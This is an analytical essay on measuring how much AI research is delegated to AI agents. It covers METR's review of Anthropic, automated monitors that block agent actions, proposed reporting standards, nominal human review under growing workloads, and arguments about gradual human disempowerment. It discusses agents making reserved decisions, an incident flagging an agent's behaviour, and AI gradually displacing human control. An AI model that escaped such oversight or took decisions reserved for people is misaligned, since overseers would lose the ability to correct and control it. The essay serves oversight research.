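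Most checking now happens without people. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 a second system at Anthropic examined more than a billion agent actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. Another Claude model reads every proposed change to the company's code, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website. These checks may make the agents' work safer, but they also delegate the review to AI, so a company that reports "100% of changes reviewed" should say who or what reviewed them.

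### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most thorough outside examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR devoted the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees to the work over eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

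METR saw a lot of information that no outsider had seen before. Its own list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes data on several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that check was dropped midway through the project, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

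The public saw even less, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge which is best.

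METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowers that factor to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

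Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code, that the median researcher in a March poll of 130 employees estimated four times as much output, and that its models improved twice as fast. The dates and baselines differ, but the multiples get smaller as the measures move from activity toward results.

A laboratory could double its pace of research while its scientists still choose every experiment. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. A laboratory could also hand every choice to agents without working any faster.

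The assessment does show that a defensible public statement can sound much more certain than the private report behind it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered this more likely to be too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

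### What companies could report instead

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen better measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper led by the research institute GovAI. They are most concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check and by leaving fewer people who know the systems well enough to check it. It can also narrow the gap, for instance if agents make fewer mistakes than people or keep fuller records.

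Several of the fourteen directly concern delegation. Each time staff make a high-stakes decision, such as approving a large training run or releasing a model, the company would survey them about how AI was involved. It would keep a list of the actions agents may take and the human approval each one needs. It would also re-examine AI-generated work to measure what share had defects, broken down by how closely people had checked it.

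The list of permissions is the most reliable of these because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It shows which decisions a company has openly delegated, though a required approval may still be a formality. The survey may miss influences that people didn't notice. METR (2026) criticized a similar survey, finding that Anthropic staff's answers about using the company's models were little evidence of the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

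Defect rates can also mislead. If engineers check the riskiest changes most closely, those changes may have more defects than the ones nobody read, and checking would appear to do harm. Assigning some changes at random to closer review would solve this. Chan and colleagues don't expect any single measure to suffice, but they would worry if AI's role in high-stakes decisions grew while the defect rate rose.

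Pistillo and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research in November 2026, propose a reporting standard that treats the work, its review, and the decisions about it separately. They consider the work nearly handed over already, so they mostly measure the review and the decisions.

| What agents could take over | What a company would report |
|---|---|
| Reviewing other agents' work | Share of planted flaws that both software and people miss; time from an agent's action to a fix |
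| Choosing research questions and experiments | Automation level for each kind of task; computing power agents may spend without approval |
| Authorizing major steps | Decisions that only people may make; share of flawed proposals that people override; any case in which an agent made a reserved decision |

Reporting a level for each kind of task would show whether the tasks AI leads are spread across a company's research or concentrated in a few lines of it, which Anthropic's 26% does not show. Suppose the company has 20 lines of research with five tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI could be leading one or two tasks in every line, with people involved everywhere. It could also be leading every task in five lines and one task in a sixth, and those five lines would then run with hardly any human direction. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to flag any line in which AI leads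 every task.

The list of decisions reserved for people matters most for delegation, because until a company says which decisions it means to keep, nobody can tell whether it has handed one over. Candidates include starting an expensive training run, releasing a model and relaxing the monitoring of agents. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve "certain decisions", but hasn't said which. Epoch AI's list of research tasks wouldn't be enough to identify them, since it includes choosing the next experiment but not relaxing the monitoring of agents.

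Pistillo and colleagues overstate the evidence here. Their summary treats the rise to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. Yet the body of the same report describes decision-making as the part that has changed least, with people still setting the overall direction and giving final approval. The 26% measures who does the work, so it can't show that a company has delegated a release decision. A more careful claim would still be worrying, because if agents prepare the options and the evidence, the executive who approves a release may be in the same position as the analysts whose early choices had largely fixed their conclusion.

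### Should companies have to report?

Companies currently choose what to disclose and when, and each uses its own measures. OpenAI has published how often agents succeed at each category of task but not automation levels, while Anthropic has published automation levels without breaking them down by category, so a reader can't tell which company has delegated more. The reports that accompany new models don't help much, because they describe a single model at its release rather than how the company runs its research.

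A company also has reasons to prefer certain answers, and those reasons can change with the audience. Before a stock-market listing, a high level of automation suggests efficiency. The *Guardian* quoted researchers who questioned on those grounds Anthropic's motives for publishing its employment report. In front of a regulator, the same company would rather appear firmly in control. Requiring companies by law to report fixed measures on fixed dates would at least stop them from choosing whichever number makes them look best. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to draft a standard quickly, with outside examiners checking the reports. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making companies report automation levels. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report.

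Confidentiality is the most serious objection. Details of how a company trains its models and uses its computing power could help competitors, and governments presumably don't want that information to spread either. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to government, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals protect less than they seem to in an industry with so few leading companies. If three report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. But a list of reserved decisions reveals almost nothing about how to build a model, so confidentiality is a weak reason for withholding it.

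Some measures take much more work than others. A company already knows its headcount and what its agents have permission to do. Tracking how researchers spend their time requires new software and intrudes on their privacy, and tracing defects back to the level of review takes the most work. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on its assessment, or roughly half a year's work for one person, not counting the time Anthropic's staff gave it. That is a modest amount of work for a company of Anthropic's size but would be a noticeable burden for a small developer, which is an argument for limiting the duty to the largest developers.

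Companies have a reason to manipulate any number that regulators watch. To report that people review a larger share of transcripts, a company could merge every ten sessions into one, which would raise the share tenfold without anyone reading more. It could lower tasks from AL4 to AL3 by adding approval buttons that people click without thinking. It could also test its reviewers with planted flaws so obvious that the reviewers catch them all. Fixed definitions would prevent the first trick. Preventing the others requires an outsider who chooses which flaws to plant and when, and who can check how people use the buttons.

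Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. If this happens as described, they would have much more access than METR had. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also narrow it, as METR found with the check on safety computing, and is most likely to do so when the numbers are unwelcome.

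## From a measurement to a forecast of human control

AI led 26% of Anthropic's research tasks by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Whether such a rise foreshadows a loss of human control depends on why institutions serve people. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues offered an explanation that connects a rate of delegation to a forecast about society.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, so companies have to make things people want and pay people to make them. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason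 to educate them. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse orders.

AI could reduce this need. If it did most of the work, wages and the taxes on them would shrink, and companies and governments would lose much of their reason to keep people productive and content. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

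Control can shift from people to AI without anyone planning it. A retailer lets software choose its suppliers because the software finds better prices, and its rivals do the same or lose customers. A ministry lets AI assess benefit claims because that shrinks the backlog. Each choice makes sense to the person who makes it, and anyone who refuses risks losing out to others who delegate.

Influence lost in one area can also weaken people in others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on their work. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of their profits lobbying for looser rules.

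Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that no longer caters to them. Either could become permanent, because people would have lost the means to reverse it.

### Proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence separately in each area.

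| Area | What they would measure |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labor and capital; share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; how much AI systems spend without supervision; how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centered industries |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that people created; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; AI's ability to move people, persuade them or invent ideologies |
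| Politics | Complexity of legislation; AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security forces; whether democratic mechanisms still change outcomes |

Some of these measures are easier to interpret than others. The complexity of laws is a proxy for whether people can still understand them, but most people found tax codes confusing long before AI. The share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes is much more relevant here, because it is a delegation rate that counts only high-stakes decisions.

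Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points lie. Neither question can be answered from a delegation rate.

### What delegation data can test

Delegation data can help test whether institutions are coming to rely less on human judgment, which is one step in the argument. The data can't show that institutions treat people well because institutions need them. Evidence for that has to come from history, such as comparisons of oil states with states that tax their citizens' work. The data also can't show that people lose influence when institutions need them less, that the loss spreads from the economy to politics, or that it is permanent.

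Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate decisions to AI may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment requires all of these to fail, and each step needs its own evidence.

Delegation data can be used to test only one link, and even there they cover judgment but not labor. In a company with ten directors and no other staff, people could make every major decision. Its delegation rate would then be close to zero, even though it paid hardly any wages.

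The measured rate can also fall as people lose control, because a decision counts as delegated only if some person is still responsible for it. Suppose AI settles 300 of a company's 1,000 decisions, a rate of 30%. The company then removes the human approver from 200 of those 300, leaving no person responsible for them. Those 200 drop out of both the delegated count and the total, so the rate falls to 100 out of 800, or 12.5%. Anyone tracking delegation therefore also needs to report how many decisions no longer have a responsible person.

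The data may be most useful early on. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If the people in those teams habitually adopt the AI's values, and the teams win because they are cheaper or faster, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people want, even with a person still in every job. A good measure of delegation might detect this change, which employment statistics would miss.

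### Objections and replies

One objection is that people have never controlled society as a whole. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) notes that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against everyone else acting together. Yet society seldom exploits individuals this way, because other people rarely collude against them. The post argues that AI systems in China and America seem just as unlikely to collude, so checks and balances should last.

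This is a good reply to stories in which AI systems band together, but Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that they do. In their account, people lose influence because companies and states compete, and having many rivals increases that competition.

Ownership is a more serious difficulty for them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay to which Kulveit also replied, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own companies, land and shares. AI could invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI earned. Wealthy people would also remain the main customers for culture. On this view, gradual disempowerment would probably leave a few people with enormous power, and everyone would lose power only if AI systems had goals their owners didn't want. The essay's guess is that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about one-tenth as likely as either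 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments on the essay that property is worth only as much as the state's willingness to protect it, and that formal power can become empty. For example, the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs from about the thirteenth century. The monarch once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money, but today has little say in either the collection or the spending. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed in the process.

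The monarch's position resembles nominal review. But measuring the delegation rate can't settle the dispute about ownership. If AI made 80% of a country's major decisions, the rate would be the same whether ten owners chose the AI's goals or nobody did.

Delegation might even increase human control. The essay argues that well-aligned AI could be more competent and less selfish than people, and so "increase our effective control of the situation". Suppose a city wants shorter waits for surgery and lets AI schedule its operating rooms. If waits fall, residents have more control over what they care about, even though a person no longer draws up the schedule. This holds only while the city chooses the goal and can take scheduling back from the AI.

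*Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* describes Bales's distinction between incapacitation, where AI undermines people's power to get what they want, and disenfranchisement, where AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. The city's residents aren't incapacitated, because they get their operations sooner. Whether they are disenfranchised depends on who sets the priorities, such as whether urgent cases come before quick ones.

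Kulveit responds by asking whose goals the AI serves. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved toward dictatorship. Requiring AI to serve "human goals" is therefore too vague a safeguard unless it specifies which humans and how others can overrule them.

Reversibility is easier to test. The hospital could switch off the scheduler for a week each year and see whether its staff can still do the work. A hospital that delegates 60% of its scheduling and passes this test has probably kept more control than one that delegates 20% and fails it.

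Some people dispute that it would be bad for humans to lose influence. Commenting on a forum post by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy declined because of the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. He suggested that a gradual, peaceful decline in human power could likewise be good from an impartial point of view. Measuring delegation more accurately won't settle this question, because it is about values.

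Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes each loss of influence worse but none that slows it, so people move toward catastrophe with little resistance. Jedlička expects conflict, countermovements and reversals, and thinks the anticipation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural norms that protect human influence, but they doubt that such limits would hold against competition. Repeated measurements could help test these views. A lasting fall in delegation after a scandal would support Jedlička, while a quick recovery would suggest that competition is stronger than resistance.

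The essay also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it has begun. This argument is reasonable if somebody can see the problem developing, which depends on whether measurements show the real trend.

### When candor changes

Let T be the true share of people who delegate and c the share of them who admit it. If nobody falsely claims to delegate, a survey reports

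M = T × c

The table shows how the survey result changes between two years in three invented cases.

| Case | True share (T) | Candor (c) | Survey result (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People become more open | 20% → 30% | 50% → 80% | 10% → 24% |
| Stigma grows | 20% → 40% | 60% → 30% | 12% → 12% |
| Candor stays the same | 20% → 30% | 50% → 50% | 10% → 15% |

In the case where people become more open, delegation grows by a factor of 1.5, but the survey shows growth by a factor of 2.4 because candor also grows by a factor of 1.6 (1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4). In the case where stigma grows, delegation doubles but the survey shows no change. Either error is plausible, since staff may speak more freely once AI becomes ordinary, or less freely after a colleague loses her job over it.

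If candor stays the same, it cancels out of the growth rate. The survey finds only half of the people who delegate in each year, so it correctly shows growth by a factor of 1.5 but understates the rise in percentage points, reporting 5 instead of 10.

A constant bias can also badly distort the forecast date for reaching a particular level. Suppose the two surveys were a year apart and a forecaster assumes that growth will continue at the same rate. In truth, delegation would rise from 30% to 50% in about 15 months. With constant candor, the forecaster starts from 15% and predicts that it will take three years. With rising candor, she starts from 24%, uses a growth factor of 2.4 and predicts ten months. (All three projections ignore the slowdown that must come as a share approaches 100%.)

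If the bias is constant, one good check corrects every year's result. For example, the researcher might examine the decisions of a random sample of people and find that half of those who delegated had denied it. She can then double each year's result. She has to repeat the check every round if the share of delegators who admit it changes. When 20% of people delegate, a check of 200 will include about 40 who did, which is enough to estimate that share only to within about 15 percentage points. That would still usually distinguish 50% from 80%.

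It therefore makes sense to repeat one design unchanged, even a mediocre one, instead of improving it every year. The wording, recruitment method, promise of anonymity and any classifier should all stay the same. If the researcher has to change something, she can give the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half for one round. Otherwise she may mistake the effect of the change for a trend.

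Attitudes can change even if the survey doesn't, so a forecaster without any checks on candor should give a range. If she thinks candor grew by a factor of 1 to 1.6, and measured delegation grew by a factor of 2.4, then actual delegation grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4.

### When reviewers run out of time

An organization can hand over decisions to AI without anyone choosing to, because its reviewers have too much to review. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, compare how fast AI agents produce decisions with how fast a person can properly verify them. When the agents are much faster, approval becomes a formality, though the records look the same as before. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* warns that this can continue for a long time before anything visibly fails.

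Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the condition for real review in one line:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' total time.

Suppose a company's AI agents propose 6,000 purchases a month and ten employees approve them. The employees have a total of 1,200 hours a month for this, or 12 minutes per purchase. A proper check takes six minutes, so they have twice the time they need. About 5% of the proposals are bad, and a proper check catches 80% of those. The number of proposals then grows by 50% a year while the staff stays the same. Once there is too little time to check every purchase properly, the employees check as many as they can and approve the rest unread.

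| Year | Proposals a month | Minutes for each | Share properly checked | Bad purchases approved a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 12.0 | 100% | 60 |
| 1 | 9,000 | 8.0 | 100% | 90 |
| 2 | 13,500 | 5.3 | 89% | 195 |
| 3 | 20,250 | 3.6 | 59% | 533 |
| 4 | 30,375 | 2.4 | 40% | 1,039 |

Little seems to change for 20 months. By the fourth year, though, 60% of approvals are nominal, and the company approves about 17 times as many bad purchases as at the start. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, and management may not notice the increase because employees catch a steady 480 bad purchases a month from the second year on.

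Real reviewers probably hurry through every file instead of skipping some of them. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that hurrying does similar damage. When a promotion cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

To see which inputs matter most, it helps to change them one at a time and look at the fourth year.

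| Change | Bad purchases approved a month in year 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,039 |
| Checks catch 90% of bad proposals, not 80% | 979 |
| Twice as many reviewers | 559 |
| Half as many bad proposals | 519 |
| Growth of 25% a year, not 50% | 252 |

Growth matters most because it compounds. Doubling the staff postpones the shortage by only 20 months, after which the company would have to double it again. Naito proves this more generally. In his example of a workload that grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the shortage by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4. These figures follow from assumed growth rates, and nobody has yet calibrated the model to a real institution.

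A forecaster should therefore measure growth most carefully. If she knows only that it lies between 40% and 60% a year, the company could be approving from about 670 to 1,490 bad purchases a month in the fourth year. The company can count proposals from its own logs, so the count doesn't depend on how candid people are. If she relied on the survey in which people became more open, she would use a growth factor of 2.4 instead of 1.5 and predict that reviewers would run out of time in under ten months instead of more than 20.

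The time a proper check takes is harder to measure. The company could plant known errors, give reviewers different amounts of time, and see how short a review can get before they miss more errors. It also needs to track how often the agents propose bad purchases, because better agents could make up for weaker review. If the number of proposals grows 50% a year, the error rate would have to fall by a third every year to keep the number of bad proposals constant.

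Reviewers who don't hurry build up a backlog instead. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at an AI company whose staff read about 50 transcripts a week, as Anthropic's do. Clearing the alerts at that pace would take almost two years, though staff would surely work faster in an emergency. A response can be slow even when review starts quickly. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, software flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

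Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks, the usual remedy for overloaded reviewers, can weaken human review because people start looking at the list of passed tests instead of the work itself. The tests may still prevent many errors, so the company could make better purchases that fewer people understand. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for a whole batch or system when nobody can honestly answer for each decision.

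Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review at patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work and the institution can't control how much is submitted. The company in the example, by contrast, could slow down its own agents, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that it won't want to if its competitors don't.

### What experts expect

Forecasts of human control differ widely, partly because forecasters are asked about different things. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, including the loss of human agency and autonomy. After each round, they could see one another's ratings and reasons and revise their own.

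The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organizations and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards in place, their average estimates stayed above 10% for only five risks and were between 5% and 10% for the rest, including loss of human agency. Extreme centralization of power was one of the five, which fits the view that disempowerment would leave a few people in charge.

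These percentages are not forecasts of permanent disempowerment, because "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilization-scale damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert could give a high number because she expected a very expensive accident. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as averages of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The experts also answered before most of the 2026 rise in AI-led research at Anthropic.

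Longer-term forecasts are even further apart. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise that Saeri and colleagues cite, estimated a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI by any route this century.

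According to Pistillo and colleagues, leading AI companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors without any human involvement by 2027 or 2028. That would remove people from an important activity, but it wouldn't show whether they could take back control of it.

Delegation data can't settle a disagreement between forecasts of 3% and 50%, because the forecasters may differ mainly about what happens after people delegate. Someone who expects disaster and someone who expects checks and balances could predict the same amount of delegation next year.

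### Two questions that data could answer

A good forecasting question specifies the data, the method, the threshold and the date, and how it will be resolved if the data never appear. "Will AI make most major corporate decisions by 2030?" is a poor one because people will disagree about which decisions are major and what it means for AI to make them, and no company publishes a list of such decisions.

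One possible question is:

- Will more than 40% of the reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR 2028 conference be fully AI-generated, according to a version of Pangram's detector chosen today?

The corresponding figure for ICLR 2026 was 21%. Anyone with access to the detector can answer this question from published reviews, without relying on reviewers' honesty. Whoever writes the question should also run the chosen version of the detector on the 2022 and 2026 reviews, to measure its false positives and make sure that a better detector isn't mistaken for a change in behavior. Reviews that the conference openly generates with AI shouldn't count. If ICLR stops publishing reviews, the question is void. A flag wouldn't prove that AI chose the review's score.

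The other question measures influence directly:

- If an independent group repeats Anthropic's coin-flip trial by the end of 2027 with at least 100 new analysts, will the agent's assigned position shift their choices by more than 80 percentage points?

The shift in 2026 was 72 points. The repeat should use the same data, instructions and rules for choosing participants, so that the only planned change is a newer Claude model. With 100 people making four choices each, the margin of error would be at least seven points, so a threshold of 73 would leave the answer largely to chance. A threshold of 80 requires a noticeable increase. If nobody runs the trial in time, the question is void, because counting it as a "no" would reward people for predicting a lack of funding.

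An independent group matters because Anthropic has an interest in the result. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear treaties rely on physical measurements that outside experts can check. Inspectors could tell apart two Russian missiles that looked identical by the neutrons they gave off. There is no comparable instrument for detecting harm from AI in advance, but outsiders can check a record of coin flips and choices without trusting the company or the analysts' memories.
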